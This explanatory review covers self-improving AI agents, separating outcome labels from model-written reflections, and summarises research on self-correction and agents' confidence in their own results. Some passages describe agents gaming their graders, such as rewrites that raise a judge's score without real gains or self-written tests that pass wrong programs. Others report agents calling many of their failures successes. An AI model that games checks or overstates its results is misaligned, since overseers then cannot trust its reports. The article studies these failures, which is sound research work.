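# Separating outcome labels from model-written reflection in self-improving AI agents

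## What is an outcome label, and what is a reflection?

A self-improving AI agent is a system built around a language model that uses the record of its past attempts to do better on later ones. Since 2023, one popular way to build such agents has been to have the model write a short explanation of what went wrong after an attempt, then include that text in its input the next time. Every system of this kind also needs a verdict on whether the attempt worked. The verdict is separate from the explanation, and can come from the same model or from a test suite, a simulator or an answer key.

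An example from *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposal for building checks into agents, illustrates the difference. An agent patches a program to fix a reported bug that makes timestamps lose their timezone offset. The test that came with the bug report now passes, but three older tests, which read timestamps in the old format, now fail.

We can record both that this attempt failed and why. It counts as a failure because the rest of the test suite had to keep passing and didn't. To explain why this happened, the agent might write that it changed the format without checking what other code reads it, and that next time it should search for that code before editing. Anyone can check that the attempt failed by rerunning the suite, but that won't establish the cause. The agent could equally blame the three old tests for being out of date, and in some repositories that would be true.

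### The basic terms

In this literature, an *agent* is a language model that acts over several steps, with tools or inside an environment such as a code repository, a website or a simulated house. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Σ is the scaffold around the model: its prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

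A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including every action the agent took and every observation it received. In practice, the stored record can be incomplete. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a memory system for web and coding agents, replaces the observations with the model's own written thinking because the observations are too long to keep. Anyone grading from such a record is partly relying on the agent's account of what happened.

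An *outcome label* is the recorded verdict on an attempt, which can be success, failure or a score. Some systems allow another value. In *MemGuard* (2026), a model labels stored attempts as verified successes, verified failures or uncertain, and is told not to infer success from the agent's confidence. A label can differ from the *ground truth*, which is whether the attempt actually achieved the task. An outcome label is *deterministic* if a fixed procedure produces it without model judgement and always returns the same verdict for the same result.

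A *reflection* is text in which a model explains why an attempt succeeded or failed and what to do next time. *Reflective memory* is a store of reflections or past episodes that the scaffold adds to the model's context on later attempts. An entry in ReasoningBank has a title, a one-sentence description and a body of advice, while other systems store plain paragraphs.

The border between label and reflection is less clear in practice than these definitions suggest. A test suite returns more than pass or fail. It also lists the tests that failed and usually prints an error. Afoud and Wu use this extra detail in their design, which they have specified but not yet fully built. Only verdicts are written to memory, so a retry might receive a line recording that one check rejected the work twice over the same missing field. That line carries much more information than pass or fail, and no model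 had to interpret anything to produce it. But it identifies only a symptom. The cause, that the agent never looked for other readers of the old format, still has to be inferred.

### Learning in text and learning in weights

An agent can improve through training, which changes its weights θ and leaves its scaffold Σ fixed, or by keeping θ fixed and rewriting Σ, for instance by adding a note to memory. After the timezone failure, a training run would use the label as a reward and adjust the weights to make the agent's actions slightly less likely. A reflective agent would instead save a note to memory about checking what else reads the format.

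Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, though more dependent on context. Scaffold changes are also readable, so a person can open the memory, find the bad advice and delete it. Early work also relied on text because researchers often couldn't change the weights. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an agent that learns from a pool of past attempts, points out that leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude were mostly available only through APIs, without access to their weights.

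Whether a system updates text or weights doesn't determine where the verdict comes from. Ren and colleagues classify systems separately by what changes and by where the signal for the change comes from, and a self-assigned grade can drive either kind of update. Finding a trustworthy signal was also a problem before language models. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to read the output and remove unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey, criticized this dependence in 1987.

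### The Reflexion loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) set out a form of the text route that many later systems borrowed. Its design has an actor that does the task, an evaluator that scores the result, and a self-reflection model that writes the explanation. The actor and the self-reflection model are language models, but the evaluator need not be.

1. The actor attempts the task and leaves a trajectory, τ₀.
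2. The evaluator M scores the trajectory, r₀ = M(τ₀). The score can be as thin as pass or fail.
3. If the attempt did not pass, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and whatever is already in memory. It writes a reflection, ideally one that picks out the action where things went astray and proposes a different one.
4. The reflection goes into memory. Shinn and colleagues usually capped the memory at one to three reflections, because the models of the time could take in only so much text.
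5. The environment resets and the actor tries again with the reflections in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the trials run out.

*Reflexion* never changes the model's weights. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still implements the design as one of its agents. In that agent, the evaluator scores the history after each action, a reward of zero triggers a reflection, and the memory keeps at most three reflections.

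Shinn and colleagues print a full run that includes both an outcome label and a reflection. The task, from a set of simulated household tasks in text called ALFWorld, was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Both objects were on desk 1. The agent picked up the mug but overlooked the lamp, then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. The log then records a failure. In its reflection, the model blames the order of the search and says it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also mentions that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second trial, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The label for the first trial was right, but the cause given in the reflection looks wrong, because the agent took the mug first both times. It probably succeeded because the reflection mentioned where the lamp was.

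The evaluator's verdict determines when the loop stops and what the reflection has to explain. A false pass ends the loop, so the agent submits a wrong answer and writes no reflection. A false failure leads the model to explain a mistake it did not make. For programming tasks, Shinn and colleagues preferred false failures, reasoning that the model may notice the faulty test and leave its program unchanged.

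### One method, several sources of verdict

How the evaluator judged an attempt depended on the task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the known answer and passed it only if the two matched exactly. The agent did not see the correct answer, but after each attempt it learned whether its own answer was correct.

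ALFWorld was more awkward because its simulator can signal that a task is complete but not that an attempt has failed. Shinn and colleagues tried two substitutes for the missing signal. One was a hand-written rule that called for a reflection if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. The other was a language model that classified the trajectory. The rule detects being stuck, which is not quite the same as failing. It also triggers when an agent takes a 31st action, even if its actions have been sensible.

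For code, Shinn and colleagues prompted the model to write a varied set of unit tests (small programs that check a function's output on chosen inputs), discarded any with invalid syntax and kept up to six. They did not use the benchmark's real tests because they wanted to report pass@1, the share of problems solved with a single submission, and an agent that consults the real tests before submitting cannot be scored that way. The model's tests were a weaker check. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, about one in six of the programs that passed them were wrong.

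*Reflexion* describes its feedback as "external or internally simulated" but uses one name for both, and "reflection" has never referred to a single source of verdicts. The paper reports a gain on HotpotQA with feedback based on an answer key, and gains on programming benchmarks with feedback from tests the model wrote itself.

### Three questions for any system

We learn little about such a system from the word *reflection*, so it helps to ask who issues the label, whether the agent can change it, and whether the agent can see it or optimise against it.

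The issuer may be the model that made the attempt, another copy of that model, a different model, a program or a person. Grading by another copy still counts as *self-grading*, even if the copy runs as a separate component. Afoud and Wu require every verdict to come from a component other than the one that did the work, but the judges in their pilot were separate calls to the same model, with the same settings and tool outputs. They concede that this meets the wording of their rule but violates its purpose, since the judges share the blind spots of the model that did the work.

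Whether the agent can change the label depends partly on file permissions. An *external verifier* is a source of verdicts that the agent can neither write nor alter. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which the agent edits two files each round, one containing its policy for playing a game and one containing the tests for that policy. Other arrangements fall in between, and *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) sorts methods by whether the verifier updates along with the agent, co-evolves with it or lags behind it, stays frozen, or is an external or programmatic check. Verdicts can change even when the model's weights are frozen, as in *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where the evaluator's checking procedures evolve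 alongside the actor's working procedures.

An agent that cannot tamper with its grader can still drift towards whatever the grader rewards. In *JET* (2026), a frozen judge model scores each rewrite of an agent program, and the next round of rewrites draws on both its scores and its written diagnostics, including those for rejected candidates. A rewrite that raises the judge's score replaces the current best program even if it doesn't improve real performance. Guo and colleagues prevented this with a hidden audit. The surrounding software fixes the audit's test cases, and the agent sees neither the cases nor the scores, only an accept or reject decision. They withhold the scores because a visible score would become a new target. Even accept-or-reject feedback leaks some information, because an agent that may keep retrying until an exact-match check accepts is, in a weak sense, searching against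 the answer key.

### Deterministic, external and correct

These questions also distinguish three properties of labels that people easily confuse, none of which implies another. A deterministic label is repeatable, an external label is one the agent cannot alter, and a correct label agrees with the ground truth.

Unit tests that a model writes for its own program are the standard example of a label that is deterministic but not external. They give the same result every time, but the model chose what they check and may have built the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the program. Conversely, a frozen judge model is external because the agent cannot alter it, but its verdict is still a model's opinion.

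Correctness is a further matter. In Afoud and Wu's phrase, "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness", because a fixed check passes anything that is wrong in a way the check does not express. Their pilot, a small one of 47 runs, produced a slightly comic example. An agent answering a factual question submitted a literal placeholder, an ellipsis where the answer belonged, and all seven deterministic checks let it through. The model judge caught it. (Writing a deterministic check for that mistake afterwards took three lines of code.)

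Exact match makes the opposite error and rejects a correct answer that is worded differently. In the timezone example, even if the patch passed every test, Afoud and Wu say that no deterministic check could determine whether it fixed the issue or only the accompanying test.

### The main methods by source of verdict

Methods grouped under reflection differ widely on these points. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafts, criticises and redrafts, and can also decide when to stop. The decision to stop is the nearest thing to an outcome label, and nothing carries over to the next task. In ReasoningBank, a model labels each trajectory without access to ground truth, then extracts lessons to store. In ExpeL, the environment scores the attempts, and a model then compares the failures with the successes.

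In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the critic the correct answer and make it restate that answer before explaining anything. Their method is called label-grounded critique memory below.

The term "reflection" applies most loosely to self-rewriting code agents, because they store the lesson as code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an agent that edits its own source code while the underlying model stays frozen. The agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and implements it. Fixed coding benchmarks then score the new version, and the agent cannot modify the process that chooses which versions to build on. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, but it uses test scores instead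 of a proof.

| Method | Source of the verdict | Can the agent change it? | Can the agent see it or optimise against it? | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues) | The same model, or a fixed number of rounds | Yes, when the model decides | Yes | Criticism and a new draft |
| Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues) | Exact match, a hand-written rule, a model classifier or self-written tests, by task | Not the exact match or the rule; a model supplies the others | Yes, after each trial | Reflections, with one to three in memory |
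| ReasoningBank (Ouyang and colleagues) | A model judge without ground truth | The verdict is the agent's own judgement | Yes, through the stored lessons | Lessons from successes and failures |
| ExpeL (Zhao and colleagues) | The environment: exact match, task completion or a matching purchase | No | Yes, through retries on training tasks | General rules drawn from past attempts |
| Label-grounded critique memory (Hassell and colleagues) | Correct answers in a labelled dataset | No | The critic sees the answers to training questions | An explanation and a general lesson |
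| Self-rewriting code agents (Zhang and colleagues) | Fixed coding benchmarks | No | Yes, through evaluation logs | A diagnosis, then new source code |

The systems in the last row vary considerably. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) includes AIDE² in its related work, which keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) keeps an archive of every version's source code and evaluation outcomes. The agents that Guo and colleagues studied also rewrite themselves, but they write the tests used to evaluate them.

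Some systems split the verdict between two sources, so they don't fit in a single row. In *VeriEvolve* (2026), a model builds the evaluators that guide an agent's improvement. A separate benchmark verifier, hidden from all models, determines which evaluators enter the search. It also exposes cases in which a model-built evaluator marked a failure as a pass.

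## Did early reflection methods gain from the reflection or from the label?

Early reflection methods gained mostly from the label, at least on tasks with a right answer. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups tested these methods without a reliable label or without the written reflection. The gains disappeared or became losses when there was no reliable label, but much of the gain often remained when only the reflection was removed, though there were exceptions.

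The 2023 experiments used older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which typically worked straight through a problem and stopped at their first answer. Newer "reasoning" models go back over their work before answering, and this has changed some of the results.

### Reflexion with a part removed

Shinn and colleagues ran one such test on their own method, Reflexion. They translated the 50 hardest problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, into Rust and ran GPT-4 on them in four ways. A single attempt solved 60%. Full Reflexion, in which the model wrote its own tests and a reflection after each failure, solved 68%. Without the tests it solved 52%, and without the reflection it solved 60%.

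Reflection alone did harm because the agent had no signal that its program was finished. It couldn't stop early, so it revised the program in every round, even if it already worked. Tests alone failed because the tests and the compiler caught errors that the next version of the program didn't address. GPT-4 apparently had to describe what was wrong before it could fix it.

This is some of the best early evidence for reflection, but it is weak. Each problem is worth two points, so full Reflexion solved 34 problems and a single attempt solved 30, a difference of four that could be luck. Dropping the tests also removes both the feedback for the next revision and the signal that determines when the loop ends, so their effects can't be separated.

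### What the self-written tests missed

GPT-4 alone solved about 80% of the Python problems in both HumanEval and MBPP. Reflexion raised that to 91% on HumanEval but lowered it to 77% on MBPP. To explain the difference, Shinn and colleagues examined the tests the model had written for itself. Programs that passed those tests were still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP.

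| Benchmark | Single attempt | Reflexion | Share of passing programs that were wrong | Share of failing programs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

The last two columns are conditional rates. The 59% for MBPP Python means that 59% of the programs that failed the tests were correct, not that the tests rejected 59% of the correct programs. Shinn and colleagues don't report how many programs passed or failed, so the two columns can't be compared as counts.

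Shinn and colleagues blame false passes for the poor result on MBPP Python, because a false pass ends the loop, whereas the agent may still recover from a false failure.

False passes can't be the whole explanation. A false pass on the first draft leaves a wrong program wrong, so it limits the gain but can't push accuracy below where it started, and MBPP Rust gained four points with the same 16% false-pass rate. To finish at 77%, the agent must have either broken some working programs or started from worse drafts than the baseline did. It had many chances to break working programs, because 59% of the failures were false. An agent can in principle recover from a false failure, but this one probably didn't always do so.

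There is also some doubt about which tests Reflexion ran before repairing code. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) says that it used the benchmark's hidden tests, but Shinn and colleagues describe only self-written tests at that point. Checking against the hidden tests would have protected correct programs from needless edits, which would make the fall on MBPP harder to explain.

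### Stopping on the true answer

On question answering, Reflexion clearly used the true answer, because it stopped retrying once its own answer matched exactly. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this use of the true answer mattered. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the loop stopped as soon as the answer was correct, while in the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

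| GPT-4, % correct | Single attempt | Stopping on the true answer | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The samples were small, with 200 questions for each of the first two benchmarks and 100 for HotpotQA. But the results went in the same direction on all three, and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern on its full test sets.

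Stopping on the true answer inflates the apparent gain because it shields every correct answer from revision. Let *a* be the model's initial accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers it repairs and *b* the share of right answers it spoils. Without the true label, accuracy after revision is

a + (1 − a)f − ab.

When the label decides when to stop, the model never revises a right answer, so the last term disappears and accuracy cannot fall, however badly the model judges its own work. In the GSM8K sample, GPT-4 began with 191 right answers and nine wrong ones. It repaired four of the wrong answers when the label decided when to stop. Without the label, the number of right answers fell to 178. If the model repaired the same four, it must also have changed 17 right answers to wrong ones.

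The formula also shows that the more accurate a model already is, the harder it is for revision to help. Revision raises accuracy only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), which is about 21 at 95.5% accuracy. GPT-4 would have had to correct wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones just to keep its accuracy the same.

On multiple-choice questions, the true label also reveals part of the answer. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so each "wrong" verdict rules one out. Guessing at random among the remaining options, with two retries, would correct half of the wrong answers. This would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% reported when the true label determined when to stop. For GPT-4, random guessing would have reached 91%, above the 85.5% it got by reviewing its answers.

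Some of the damage in the unaided condition came from the wording of the request, because asking for problems encourages the model to find some. Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt on GPT-4-Turbo, which initially scored 91.5% on GSM8K. After one round, accuracy fell to 88.0% when the prompt asked the model to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain. None of the prompts they tried improved accuracy.

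"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" argues that a fair comparison has to count the extra model calls. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 debating one another used nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers, with no criticism, reached 88.2%.

### Finding errors and fixing them

*Self-Refine*, in which one model drafts, criticises and redrafts, had shown the same weakness a few months earlier. Madaan and colleagues reported an average improvement of about 20 points across seven tasks, but the gains on mathematics were 0 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.2 for both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

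This happened because, in 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its initial answers were wrong. Even if every problem it raised was in a wrong answer, it must have approved roughly three in four of its mistakes. When Madaan and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which solutions needed revising, the gains grew to 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 0.7 for GPT-4.

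The large gains came from tasks with no single right answer. In dialogue, GPT-4's refined replies had a preference score of 74.6%, against 25.4% for its first drafts. The content of the feedback clearly mattered on these tasks. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The argument that gains come from the label rather than the reflection applies to correctness, not to style.

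Even on open-ended tasks, part of the gain could come from better instructions. On one of the seven tasks, writing a sentence that contains a long list of given words, Madaan and colleagues reported that self-correction raised ChatGPT's score from 44 to 67. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt stated the requirements more fully than the initial prompt. When they put the requirements into the initial prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

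A model may fail to correct itself because it can't find the error, or because it finds the error but can't fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as they change places. Each solution came with a record of its first mistake, if it had one. On four of the five tasks, people without special training marked the mistakes and agreed almost perfectly with one another.

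GPT-4 was the best at finding the first mistake, or correctly reporting that there was none, but it was right only 52.87% of the time. To test whether a model could fix mistakes, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake in its own solution. The model went back to that step, generated a different one and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made 0% to 11% of the right answers wrong. Going back to a random step corrected fewer wrong answers and usually made more right answers wrong.

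People often and rightly cite "LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location" as evidence that models can fix errors they can't find, but its method involved no written explanation. PaLM 2 received the error's location and generated that step again. The location is a more detailed kind of label, and the rest of the gain came from resampling.

The error location also had to be fairly accurate. In simulations, going back to the suspected step did more good than harm on most of the tasks once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time. Even with perfect locations, going back can lower the accuracy of a model that is already strong. On the object-tracking task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would drop to 92.8%.

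### Is a true label enough without reflection?

If the gains come mostly from the label, a model should improve when it gets one even if it writes nothing about its mistakes. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test of this on planning, graph colouring and Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. A reliable program checked each answer and, depending on the condition, sent back only the verdict, named the first error or named all of them. In another condition, the model received the original question again, with no mention of the failed attempt, until an answer passed. The gains from asking again were comparable to the gains from feedback.

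Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, compared Reflexion with plain retrying under a fixed budget, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Step-by-step prompting with retries beat Reflexion on Game of 24, HumanEval and HotpotQA. Reflection uses more of the budget because the model must write it and then reread it in every later attempt. Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion to overtake plain retrying on HumanEval if the budget is large enough, so their result measures value for money more than the best achievable score.

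In Shinn and colleagues' HotpotQA experiments, by contrast, agents without reflection also retried the questions they had failed but solved none of them. In another comparison, adding a reflection raised the score by eight points more than adding only the record of the last attempt. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, agents with and without reflection restarted under the same hand-written rule. The agent without reflection stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial, while the one with reflection went on to complete 130 of 134 tasks.

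These results are hard to reconcile fully, but variety between attempts probably explains part of the difference. Retrying helps only if the next attempt differs from the last. Potamitis and Arora found that plain retries on Game of 24 did better at higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random. A reflection also makes the next attempt different by changing what the model reads. In ALFWorld, it can also give the model useful facts from the last attempt, such as where the lamp was, even if its diagnosis of the failure is wrong.

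Whether extra detail helps also depends on whether the label is true. Chen, Tao and colleagues gave four models either a bare verdict on their programs or the verdict with details of the failed test: the input, the expected output and the actual output. They did this once with the benchmarks' own tests and once with tests the models had written. On a stricter version of HumanEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 89.0%. These were its scores after two rounds of repair:

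| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verdict only | Verdict with details |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's tests | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Its own tests | 86.6% | 79.3% |

The details helped when the verdicts were true but made things worse when they were unreliable, presumably because a wrong expected output gives the model a specific reason to make a change that breaks its program. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on these problems, with smaller losses. About 90% of the expected outputs in its own tests were correct, but all ten were correct in only 59% of its ten-test suites.

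Self-written tests helped more on harder problems. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% after two rounds of pass/fail feedback from its own tests. More of its programs were wrong on these problems, so a failed test more often indicated a real error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score showed no net change.

### Do reasoning models change the answer?

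The conclusion still holds for most tasks. But newer models rarely show the steep losses of 2023, and they can improve unaided when an answer is easy to check. The tests below date from June 2025 to June 2026, so they don't cover the strongest current models.

Reasoning models do much of their checking inside a single response. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what this checking achieves in eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. It treated everything after a model's first possible answer as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections only confirmed the previous answer, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection made up 17% to 48% of the generated text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

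That gain is small, but it came without any outside verdict at the time. Models also seem able to recover from mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning, and all the models showed some ability to recover. DeepSeek-R1 was the only one that didn't lose much accuracy.

True labels also still have a role earlier, during training, when developers reward many reasoning models for answers that a program can verify. Kang and colleagues studied a related kind of training, in which smaller models learn from finished solutions by larger ones. Using only correct solutions and keeping the total amount of text equal, they compared solutions containing six candidate answers with solutions cut off after the first. Models trained on the longer solutions were about four points more accurate. Nearly all of that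 gain came from getting the first answer right, and only 0.3 points came from later correction.

Asking a reasoning model to revise its answer usually helps little. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports only marginal gains from adding self-correction methods to such models. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields from mathematics to law. Each problem had a checklist, and an answer passed only if it met every item. Over five turns without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate went from 29.5% to 31.3%, GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1% and DeepSeek-R1's from 8.1% to 7.9%. The models could decide when to stop, and on average they stopped around the third or fourth turn with most answers still incomplete, in effect giving their own work a false pass.

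Scores rose sharply with feedback on which checklist items an answer had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without marking what it had missed, it reached 75.8%, so the model could evidently find and fix many of the omissions itself once it knew the criteria. But the researchers built most of the checklists from reference answers, so a checklist may also reveal part of the solution, and not all of the improvement reflects better error-finding.

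*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) provides the main counter-evidence. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues had five models review their answers without outside feedback. The clearest case was SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Across the five models, revision turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

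SAT fits the earlier explanation quite well. The model judges its own answers, but it follows a procedure that leaves little room for opinion. On two harder reasoning benchmarks, revision changed up to 13% of all answers from right to wrong. Most models still gained overall, but a few scores fell slightly and the strongest models gained little. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 34.2% to 35.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Stav and colleagues compared two passes with one and didn't test several independent attempts, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

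Coding agents allow a more practical test because they can run programs as they work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied agents on 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, where an issue counts as resolved when the agent's fix passes the benchmark's own tests. They changed four models' instructions to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The number of resolved issues changed by 0 to 13 per model, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

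Without special instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 83.6% of the issues and resolved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and resolved 71.8%. The agents' test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check a condition. The agents often seem to have used tests to see what a program did, without producing a pass-or-fail result.

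## How accurately do agents judge their own results, and do they favour themselves?

Agents overrate their own results, often by a wide margin. In tests from 2026, they reported many of their failures as successes but hardly ever reported a success as a failure. Some models also rate work more highly when they have just produced it. But favouritism can't explain most of the error, because models are also too confident about other models' work and about tasks they haven't started.

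A grader may be too generous overall, for instance by giving an 80% chance of success to attempts that succeed 40% of the time. Anyone with a sample of true outcomes can correct this by scaling the estimates down. A grader may also be unable to tell good attempts from bad ones. This is much harder to fix, because both kinds of attempt get the same scores and rescaling can't separate them.

The usual measure of how well a grader separates successful attempts from failed ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the grader scores a randomly chosen successful attempt higher than a randomly chosen failed one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. For a grader that gives verdicts instead of scores, a simpler measure is its *leniency*, the probability that it marks a wrong result as correct.

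### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 coding tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software issues whose fixes average 107 lines across about four files. Each model wrote patches as an agent, and separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it and after the patch was finished. The copies could read the repository but couldn't run code, so they didn't see any test results.

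| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate three-quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

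After finishing the work, agents estimated their chance of success at 2 to 3.5 times the true success rate on average. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

The estimates made after the work also did little to distinguish successful patches from failed ones. Gemini's AUROC of 0.51 is about what guessing would produce. The other two models did slightly better, but each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT's 0.58 is 0.46 to 0.70. A system that accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70% would have accepted 72% of the failures.

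Reading the finished patch may even have made the models worse at judging their own work. All three had a slightly higher AUROC before starting, when they had only the issue and the repository, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting, which it might not know. After reading the patch, it judged the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

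During the work, the estimates dropped. Claude's average went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. But it lost more confidence in the attempts that would succeed (46 points) than in those that would fail (38 points). When another copy of Claude then reviewed the finished patches, the average went back up to 61%. A model evidently doesn't have a fixed amount of optimism that we can measure once and subtract. The estimate depends heavily on what the model sees and what the prompt asks. (The prompt used during the work asked about signs of confusion, which may partly explain the doubt.)

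These results probably understate how well a coding agent can judge its own work when it can run its program. An agent that runs a relevant test and sees it fail has a much better reason to doubt its patch than one that can only read the patch. But tests can miss important errors, and many tasks have no test that the agent can run.

### Does it help to ask for bugs?

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different prompt for reviewing finished patches, which told the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating how likely the patch was to be correct. This lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. The share of failed patches with estimates of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%.

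The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates without improving its ability to tell good patches from bad ones. Its estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, and its AUROC didn't improve. A simple rescaling of the ordinary estimates, fitted to the true outcomes, reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

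Looking for bugs seems to have given the other two models some extra information. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. These differences could still be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

One case shows how prompting a reviewer to look for bugs can help. A patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the new field through the code, correctly found that a later function would leave it out of the results, and gave the patch 25%. This kind of review costs about 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary one.

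Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. A vote among several models can therefore repeat an error they all make.

### Are newer agents better?

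The best newer agents seem to recognise more of their failures, but the improvement is uneven and agents still often overrate their own results. Tests of the newest models used different tasks or questions from earlier tests, so comparisons between them are rough.

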